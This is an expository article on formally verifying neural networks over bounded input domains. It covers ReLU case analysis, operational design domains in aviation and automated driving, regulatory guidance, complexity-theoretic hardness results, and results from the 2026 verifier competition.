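# Bounded input domains and the tractability of verifying neural networks

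## What it means to verify a neural network over a bounded input domain

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Training fits a network's internal numbers to data, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading those numbers, so engineers usually run it on many examples and count the mistakes. A proof also covers the inputs in the set that nobody has tried. Proofs that cover every input a network can receive exist mainly for networks that take a handful of numbers, each within known limits. Such proofs are much harder to obtain, and often hard even to state, when the inputs are photographs, molecules or sentences.

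### Networks, domains and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. In most of the networks that people have formally verified, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and constants stay fixed after training, so the network is a function f from m numbers to n numbers, where m is the input dimension.

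Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A network with two inputs and three ReLUs computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

which always equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

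It is less clear what this one computes. It returns 3.049 at (3, 2) and 9.026 at (4, 9), so a reasonable guess is that it also returns the larger number, with a small error.

To prove the guess, we must first specify which inputs it covers and how large an error is acceptable. The *input domain* is the set of all inputs the claim covers. The simplest way to describe it is to give a lower and an upper limit for each input number, which defines a box. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 10. A *property*, or specification, is a precise statement that the outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated set. Here, the property is that f(x₁, x₂) differs from the larger input by at most 0.1. Many properties have a simpler form, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where X is a set of inputs and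 Y is a fixed set of acceptable outputs.

The guess is wrong, because the network returns 10.853 at (10, 0). The term containing −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ drops to zero whenever x₂ is less than about 0.0885 times x₁, and in that thin wedge the other terms overshoot. Neither test point lay in the wedge. An input in the stated set that breaks the property, such as (10, 0), is called a *counterexample*.

If both inputs instead run from 1 to 10, the wedge lies outside this smaller square, and two cases remain. Where x₂ is the larger input, the network reduces to −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07; where x₁ is the larger, it reduces to 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07. In each case the error is linear, so its extreme values occur at the corners of the region, and checking them shows that the error never exceeds 0.07 at any of the infinitely many points in the square. Software that verifies larger networks also reasons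 by cases, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases.

### Testing, proof and the answers a verifier gives

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain that finding n failing inputs through testing proves only that at least n exist, whereas a security guarantee requires reason to believe that the number is below some upper bound. More tests do not provide that upper bound when the inputs form a continuum. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered even that insufficient to show that its networks had no faulty behaviour.

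A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never returns "holds" for a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

The square from 1 to 10 shows how a tool can be sound without being complete. Suppose the property is that f never exceeds 11, which is true because the highest value f reaches there is about 10.04. A quick method finds the largest value of each ReLU term separately and adds them up, which gives an upper bound of 19.74. This bound is too high because it combines the largest value of ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), which needs x₂ = 10, with the largest value of ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂), which needs x₂ = 1, and no input has both. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so a tool that stops there has to answer "unknown".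 Cutting the square into smaller pieces and bounding each one again (branch and bound) recovers the lost precision but takes more time. On deep networks, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers struggle to scale because their running time grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose too much precision to prove much.

Anyone can check an alleged counterexample by running the network on it. A claim of proof is harder to check from outside, and accepting one largely means trusting the tool. The rules of the annual competition for verifiers reflect this. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

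Even that check becomes ambiguous near the boundary of a property, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones. The 2026 organisers therefore let a counterexample overrule a rival's proof only if the input meets the specification exactly and the output, recomputed in a fixed software environment, violates the property with no tolerance. In practice, "sound" often means sound for an idealised version of the network that uses exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that, because of rounding in their own solver, its soundness was not guaranteed.

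Software often rescales inputs before they reach the network, and Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) warn in *The CAISAR Platform* that the usual specification format leaves this step out. Limits on the rescaled values then have no stated connection to what the sensor measured.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

People may call an input domain bounded because every input number has a lower and an upper limit, because the network reads only a few numbers, or because somebody knows which inputs will occur in use. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a domain can be bounded in one sense without being bounded in the others.

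Setting limits on the inputs takes almost no effort. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. After scaling, each number lies between 0 and 1, so the domain is a box. With 256 brightness levels per number, the box contains about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. Nearly all of them look like television static, so a property that had to hold throughout the box would mostly concern static.

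Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network expressible in linear real arithmetic (sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "for all"), even when the inputs range over all real numbers. The three-ReLU network that computes the maximum is correct for all real inputs. Limits on the inputs still matter because they reduce the computation needed for proofs and because many useful properties are true only within them.

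The aircraft state that an ACAS Xu network takes as input is also bounded in the second sense. Its five numbers are the other aircraft's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A proof over the whole box covers every combination of these values, however implausible, so it doesn't require knowing how often each one occurs. That knowledge matters when the proof fails, because a counterexample such as (10, 0) above is a serious defect if the network will receive such inputs but harmless otherwise.

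Knowing which inputs will occur in use doesn't require a small input dimension either. If a network will only ever face a fixed list of a thousand images, testing it on all of them verifies it, but such lists are rare. Goodfellow and Papernot note that verification first requires a definition of the legal inputs, the ones the model ought to classify correctly, and that this set is often much larger than the test set. For photographs of animals or road signs, nobody has a formula that separates the legal inputs from the rest of the box.

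### Global properties and local robustness

A *global property* is stated over the whole input domain. For example, Katz and colleagues checked that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Someone who understands aircraft had to write that rule, and could do so because it can be expressed in terms of the networks' inputs, such as distance, angle and speed.

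The correct output for an image is hard to define in terms of pixels. Bollig observes that writing down when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. Alberti and colleagues write that functional specifications for images and text are often impractical, if not impossible.

*Local robustness* can be specified without the missing rule. It requires the network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. For a given x₀ and a distance δ, every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ must receive the same label as x₀. Under the most common measure of distance, this means that each number in the input may change by at most δ. Because the other answers are compared with the network's answer at x₀, the person writing the specification doesn't have to define what a dog is, only to agree that changes this small shouldn't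 matter.

Local robustness is a much weaker property than correctness. A network that classifies every input as "cat" is locally robust at every point. Each proof also covers only the region around one chosen input, and Goodfellow and Papernot note that there is no way to enumerate all the inputs around which one would want such a proof. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls the practice of choosing these inputs from a dataset "data as specification" and reports that the regions verified this way were too small to contain the test set inputs.

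A classifier that gives more than one answer over a connected domain cannot be robust at every input, since somewhere two neighbouring inputs must fall on opposite sides of a boundary between labels. Katz and colleagues instead required that nearby inputs produce nearly equal output values. Checking this means comparing two copies of the network on two inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. They managed it only for small networks. Nine years later, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which proposes a faster method, reported that existing global verifiers could handle tens of neurons at most, while local ones could handle thousands. Katz and colleagues' property can be checked without a rule for the right answer, but proving it shows only that the network is consistent. Such a rule is needed to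 prove that the network is right across the whole domain.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that a narrow system can be checked where an open-ended one cannot. Tests on two systems that Boeing developed offer some initial support. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, checked local robustness for a landing assistant that reads 8 numbers, and every query took less than a second. On an image classifier that reads 195,075 numbers, with a perturbation limit of 0.001, the same verifier reached its two-hour limit on 12 of 20 images. However, the comparison overstates the support for the claim because the image network was also far larger, with roughly 100,000 neurons against a few hundred.

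Aviation engineers rely on a careful version of the claim. In a talk hosted by the engineering software vendor MathWorks, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace presents a method for networks over "low-dimensional, well-defined, and bounded input spaces", a phrase that roughly covers all three meanings of "bounded". The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one.

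Advocates of narrow AI use the idea of formal verification more loosely. Keep The Future Human, an essay in favour of AI tools over general-purpose systems, calls for guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do. It proposes getting them from formally verified programs, though with AI architectures quite different from today's.

Some doubts about verification come from people who work on it. *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), a joint study by Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, concluded that formal methods needed further research before they could handle high-dimensional models, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in 2026. Others doubt that formal proof can contribute much to AI safety at all. One proponent of formal proof replied to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a LessWrong post, that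 nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved.

That answer is strongest where the designer can choose the network's inputs, which a narrow task doesn't always allow. Keep The Future Human defines narrow AI as AI trained for a particular task or small set of tasks, and gives image recognition as an example. An image classifier is narrow by that definition, but it takes in thousands of numbers for which nobody can write down the right answer.

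## Describing the input domain in aviation and automated driving

To verify a network, engineers must first define the set of inputs that the proof will cover. How hard this is depends on what the inputs are. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, they can list five measured quantities and the limits of each. For a self-driving car, they usually start from a description of the roads and weather in which the car may drive, but the network's inputs are pixel values, which that description does not specify.

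### Operational design domains

The car industry calls such a description an operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The 2021 edition, quoted in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024), defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other drives only within a fixed geographical area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

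The 25 mph limit is precise, but two engineers could disagree about whether a hazy afternoon counts as fair weather. In its standard 34503, ISO (2023) sets out a hierarchy of attributes so that manufacturers, cities and insurers can describe an ODD in the same terms. It has three main groups:

- **Scenery** is everything that stays in place, such as junctions, lanes, signs and the road surface. A traffic light counts as scenery even though its signal changes.
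- **Environmental conditions** include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The standard applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, where a car drives itself only under stated conditions. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will be used. A car whose ODD excludes snow might still work in a city where it snows twice a year. According to ISO, no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, so the car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. The standard does not set requirements for monitoring the attributes.

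Even a modest description covers many situations. An ODD with ten attributes, each with five possible values, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A simulator that tested one combination per minute would need more than 18 years to test them all. Most of the values also cover a continuous range of conditions. "Light rain" includes many rainfall rates, drop sizes and wind directions, so one test in light rain samples a single point in that range.

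### How long a real list gets

Ten attributes are far too few to describe a real car's input domain. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had named road types, geography, speed range, weather and "other domain constraints". In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) collected the factors that had mattered in the autonomous vehicle projects they had worked on. Their long list of "other" constraints includes road friction, glare, electromagnetic interference, out-of-date maps, local driving customs, blue stop signs and horizontally mounted traffic lights.

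The ODD is only one of four axes in their scheme. Another covers the objects and events that the car must recognise and respond to, from funeral processions to a bouncing drink can that a sensor might mistake for an obstacle. A third covers the car's own manoeuvres and modes of operation, including going through a car wash. The last covers faults and limitations, such as insects smashed on a sensor. For every combination of factors across the four axes, the developer must either declare it out of scope or show that the car handles it. With 100 entries on each axis, there would be 100 million combinations of one entry per axis, and more because entries on the same axis can occur together.

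Even the unlikely combinations matter, because Koopman and Fratrik warn that in a large fleet, unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. A situation that one car meets once in a million hours would arise about every twelve days in a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day.

The paper is a checklist drawn from experience, and it does not measure how much each factor contributes to accidents. It describes the list as "almost certainly incomplete" and adds that getting every item right would still not establish safety. Developers of a vehicle with a limited ODD can skip many of the entries. For example, a shuttle that runs by day on one private road doesn't need to cope with toll booths. However, even the shorter list only describes conditions, and a verifier needs a set of network inputs.

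### From words to pixels

Take "daylight, light rain" as the description and a network that reads camera images. The property's input set, X, should then contain every image that the camera could produce in daylight and light rain, and no others. In principle, this set is easy to define. Let w be a complete account of a scene, including the shape and colour of every object, the position of the sun and the drops on the lens. Let r(w) be the image that the camera takes of that scene. Then

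X = { r(w) : w is a scene in daylight and light rain }.

In practice, nobody can write X down in a form that a verifier can use. The description fixes two features of w and leaves the rest unspecified, including any objects in the road. Nobody has an exact formula for r either, since it combines the physics of light with the behaviour of a particular camera.

A collection of photographs could substitute for X, but even checking the network on an image for each of the 9.8 million combinations above would prove nothing about the images in between. A box that contains all the images would cover those gaps, but it would be too large. A white van or a black tyre can appear in almost any part of the view, so each pixel can take nearly any value from black to white. The smallest box around the rainy daylight images is therefore close to the box of all possible images.

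The name of a condition is also a poor guide to how it changes the pixels. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) simulated disturbances on an urban road. "Low sun" sounded the mildest but was the strongest, because it put the whole road in shadow.

Ryan and McDermid argue that this gap undermines testing as well as proof. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and which tests to run, but the domain in which the network works may have quite different boundaries. Fog, for example, may be much harder for people than for the network, or the reverse. As evidence, they show a photograph of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus, and cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They propose probing the trained network to find where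 it works, and then designing the rest of the system to allow for the conditions in which it doesn't.

They present a short position paper without an experiment and say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. They also claim that tightening the ODD will at best "plug a few more holes", but two examples are not enough to establish that. The Tempe collision could equally support using a better list, since the pedestrian was crossing away from a junction and Koopman and Fratrik's list includes that case.

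An operational design domain (ODD) is useful even if no verifier can take it as input. ISO expects developers to derive test scenarios from it, including some at its boundary and some outside it. A city council can put one in a contract for an automated transport service, and a manufacturer can use one to tell buyers what its car cannot do. For these purposes the description has to be clear to people, but it doesn't have to define a set of images.

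### Inputs that instruments measure

For many avionics functions, the conditions in the description are the same quantities that the network takes as input. The distance to another aircraft, for example, is both a physical condition and, apart from sensor error, an input to the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier can therefore use the limits in the description directly, and a simple comparison shows whether a new input lies within them.

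Safety engineers are used to descriptions of this kind. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a physical component built for a certain temperature range, where a simple sensor check detects when the temperature is outside it. A presentation by Collins Aerospace (2023) likened inputs near the boundary of an ODD to the abnormal inputs in the robustness tests of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. A tester can choose values just inside and just outside a numerical boundary, but it is much less clear which images lie just outside "light rain".

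Some machine learning applications in aviation have inputs as hard to describe as those of a self-driving car. EASA chose three use cases for MLEAP, its research project on approving machine learning applications. Two of them, transcribing air traffic control speech and inspecting aircraft by camera, have such inputs. The third is drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, whose inputs are easier to describe.

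### What regulators ask for

EASA's main guidance on the subject is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the network. To get from the first to the second, developers have to turn a description of the world into a description of inputs. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do this. The paper identifies defining the two domains, and keeping the links between them traceable, as a key remaining challenge.

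ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, examined where formal methods could help applicants meet the guidance. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. This is a less demanding test than a network that steers an aircraft. The partners combined formal methods with statistical techniques to assess data quality, the model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. They concluded that formal methods can serve as evidence for a set of EASA's certification objectives, but they did not recommend particular tools.

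EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, drawn up in response to the European Union's AI Act, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation on the proposal and plans for a second in 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has also drawn on EASA's framework. In its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, it judges that existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately address machine learning.

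Industry is writing a more detailed standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Conventional certification relies on tracing source code back to requirements that people wrote. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that nobody can directly trace the low-level design of a trained model in this way. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and it will exclude functions above design assurance level C, the middle of five levels that reflect how serious a failure would be. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development that month.

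For road vehicles, the United Nations has prepared two parallel texts, Draft Regulation No. 185 for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a global technical regulation that other countries, such as the United States, can use. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month. However, under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object to Draft Regulation No. 185. It therefore cannot enter into force before late January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

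Under the draft global text, a manufacturer must describe the system's ODD, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN texts do not yet prescribe a vocabulary for doing so. In May 2026 the responsible working group listed "ODD description taxonomy" among the items that the original versions had not addressed, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers can use ISO's scheme in the meantime.

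The UN rules do not depend on formal proof either. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group, explained in a session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. UN News lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials as the ways to support that argument.

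### How a description goes wrong

If a description omits an attribute that matters, the system can fail while every listed condition is within its limits. For example, a developer might validate a car in a region where traffic lights are vertical and then deploy it where they are horizontal. If the ODD lists only road type, weather and speed, it does not capture this change. Two test recordings with the same description but very different error rates are a warning sign, because something outside the description must account for the difference. When the inputs are measurements, the missing attribute may be a quantity that the network never receives. A proof over the box remains valid, but the proved property may no longer be enough to make the system safe.

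The behaviour of other drivers is easy to miss when describing the input domain. ISO treats it as part of a test scenario, not the operational design domain (ODD), so two cities with the same ODD can have very different traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, asked the UN working group to correct a sentence in its draft guidance because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

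A description can also wrongly treat attributes as independent. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and is dark 30% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 3% for rain in the dark, but if half the rain falls in the dark, the true figure is 5%. A test plan based on 3% gives the condition too little weight, and failures are then more frequent than predicted. Attributes can also be correlated in the training data. If all the rainy footage comes from one city, good results in rain may depend on features of that city and get worse when it rains elsewhere.

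Setting limits on each attribute separately also allows combinations that cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30°C. Testers waste time on them, and a verifier working on measured inputs may return a counterexample that no aircraft could produce. Engineers can remove such cases by adding constraints that link the inputs, but a mistaken constraint would also remove real cases. ISO's format has rules for conditional statements and relationships between attributes. WMG proposed that the UN guidance recognise dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes.

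Even when the description is complete and accurate, most combinations go untested. In the example with ten attributes, five drives can include every value of every attribute if the first drive uses the first value of each, the second drive the second value, and so on. A report could then truthfully claim that the tests covered every listed condition, although they covered only five of the 9.8 million combinations. A stricter target is to cover every pair of values from different attributes. There are 1,125 pairs and each drive includes 45, so this takes at least 25 drives. Those 25 drives would still miss most of the 15,000 combinations of three values.

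Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations of factors can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each factor individually. Such a failure typically disappears when testers remove any one of the factors, so it is hard to find by changing one condition at a time. The European Commission's proposed wording for the UN guidance accordingly suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, and by how these depend on one another. A proof over a box of measured inputs covers every combination of those inputs within the box, if the verifier can finish it.

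## How input dimension and network size set the cost of a proof

Whether a verifier can finish depends on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, and the size and depth of the network. An engineer can estimate beforehand how much computation a proof will need from these factors and from how existing tools perform on similar problems.

### Counting grid points

The simplest way to check a network is to evaluate it on a grid of inputs. With 100 values per input, a network with five inputs has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ grid points, which a computer running a million evaluations a second can finish in under three hours. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, the same grid has 10⁶¹⁴⁴ points. Even with only two values per input, it has more than 10⁹²⁴.

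Even the five-input grid leaves gaps between its points. To cover them, we need a bound on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, and the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. Every possible input is within about 0.005 of a grid point, so its output differs from the output at that point by at most about 0.005L. If L is 10 and the output is within its limit by at least 0.06 at every grid point, the property holds for every possible input.

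L is hard to find. Multiplying the largest amplification in each layer gives a valid L, but for deep networks it is usually far too high to be useful. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). With two or more hidden layers, even approximating it is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

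### Counting linear pieces

The number of linear regions in a ReLU network is a rough measure of the work needed to verify it, and a more useful one than the number of grid points. Within each region, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is a linear function and standard software can check the whole region at once.

The network that approximates the larger of two numbers has three ReLUs, which could combine in 2³ = 8 on/off patterns. Each ReLU switches along a straight line in the input plane, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one pattern never occurs. Here all three lines pass through (0, 0), which leaves six pieces. Only three of them overlap the square from 0 to 10, and only two overlap the square from 1 to 10, which is why checking two cases was enough there.

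For one hidden layer of n ReLUs on d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. To see why, add one more ReLU to a layer of n. The new ReLU switches along a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, which the existing surfaces cut into at most R(n, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two, so R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1), and the formula follows from this rule.

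For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. With ten inputs, it gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ regions. Once d is as large as n, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur, as with a layer of 300 ReLUs that reads 3,072 pixel values.

The d in the formula is the effective input dimension, which is the number of inputs that vary in the problem. If a property fixes all but three pixel values, d is 3, however many inputs the network has.

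Adding layers raises the limit on the number of regions. A ReLU in the second hidden layer receives a different linear function in each region the first layer creates, so the second layer can divide each region again. A network with h hidden layers of n ReLUs each has at most R(n, d)ʰ regions, a limit that grows roughly like nʰᵈ. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Since R(50, 5) is about 2.4 million, the limit is about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ for the same 300 ReLUs in one layer. The true number may be far lower.

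Depth can also multiply the pieces in practice, as a small example shows. The function

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. In effect it stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half. Feeding the result into a second copy of t gives two peaks, and every further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces. The same 20 ReLUs in one layer on one input produce at most 21.

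### What complexity theory rules out

Counting regions shows how much computation one method needs, but a better method might avoid most of them. Complexity theory addresses whether any method can be fast in every case.

*Reluplex* sets out to prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and that a "yes" is easy to confirm. Knowing which ReLUs are on at the counterexample is enough to confirm a "yes", because the remaining problem is linear. The hardness half of the proof uses 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "A or not B or C".

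Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks with components inspired by this proof. One construction with the same number of ReLUs as theirs works as follows. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", one ReLU computes

ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

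Fractional inputs would break this reduction, because setting every input to ½ makes every clause look true. Two more ReLUs per variable detect them by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these values. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that settled every such question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

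Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer and for very simple specifications.

This construction uses one input for every logical variable, so its hard cases have many inputs. It doesn't show whether verification is also hard with only five. If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers h are both fixed, a verifier can list all the regions and solve a linear problem in each. This takes time polynomial in n, but the exponent is roughly h times d. With five inputs and six hidden layers, the time grows roughly as n³⁰, which is impractical.

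One could still hope for an algorithm in which d affects only a separate factor of the running time, as in 2ᵈ × n². A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. One example is deciding whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs, which takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a fixed power of n. With five inputs, the first factor is 7,776 however many ReLUs the network has.

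Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm. They connect the simplest verification question, whether the output ever exceeds zero, to a graph puzzle. Each vertex in the graph has one of k colours, and the goal is to find k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. Trying every combination takes roughly mᵏ steps for a graph with m vertices. If 3-SAT needs exponential time, as the widely believed exponential time hypothesis states, no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

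The proof

converts any such graph into a network with one hidden layer whose output is positive for some input exactly when the k vertices exist. The difficult part is keeping the number of inputs proportional to k, because a few inputs must then encode choices from a long list of vertices. Ordinary NP-hardness proofs don't have this restriction. A verifier that needed far fewer than nᵈ steps in every case would solve the graph problem faster than the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis holds, listing the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

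A small input dimension is not enough by itself to make verification tractable. If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one input. This is probably because a single number between 0 and 1 can hold a long string of binary digits, and applying the folding function t repeatedly can extract them one at a time, so one input can encode many binary inputs. Approximating a network's maximum output within any factor is also NP-hard, so accepting a rough answer does not help in the worst case.

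### Why the worst case does not settle practical ones

These theorems show that some networks of a given size are hard to verify, but a trained network may be much easier. Often many of its ReLUs are always on or always off for inputs in the stated set. These stable ReLUs need no separate cases, so a problem with u unstable ReLUs has at most 2ᵘ cases, however many ReLUs the network contains. A verifier can also skip every region that a quick bound has shown to be safe.

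Even networks built like those in the hardness proof can be easy to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ possible settings. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 instances, and the overall winner often took less than a second on each. However, ordinary 3-SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, so the result shows only that the hard cases begin at larger sizes.

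It is also possible to make an easy network harder without changing what it computes. Suppose a ReLU always receives a positive number z, so that it simply passes z on. We can replace it using the identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

where c lies in the middle of z's range. The output is the same, but a stable ReLU has become two unstable ones. Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, makes benchmark networks harder on this principle. The cost of a proof therefore depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

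### What the 2026 competition measured

The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, gives the broadest public evidence on how much computation verification takes in practice. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit set by the person who proposed the benchmark. The regular track, the main part of the competition, contained 3,373 instances from the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants had voted for.

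The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers penalised one of its answers. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 solved and no penalised answers.

Ladner and colleagues list an "effective input dimension" and a parameter count (the number of weights and constants) for each benchmark. The table below shows some of these numbers beside the winner's results.

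| Benchmark | Effective input dimension | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN, which generates images | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
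| MalBeWare, which classifies malware | about 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table and had the lowest share of instances solved, while α,β-CROWN solved nearly every instance of two benchmarks with networks about a thousand times larger. Input dimension is a better predictor. In the six regular benchmarks with at most six varying inputs, α,β-CROWN solved 390 of 391 instances. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve in the whole track, 206 came from benchmarks whose networks take images as input.

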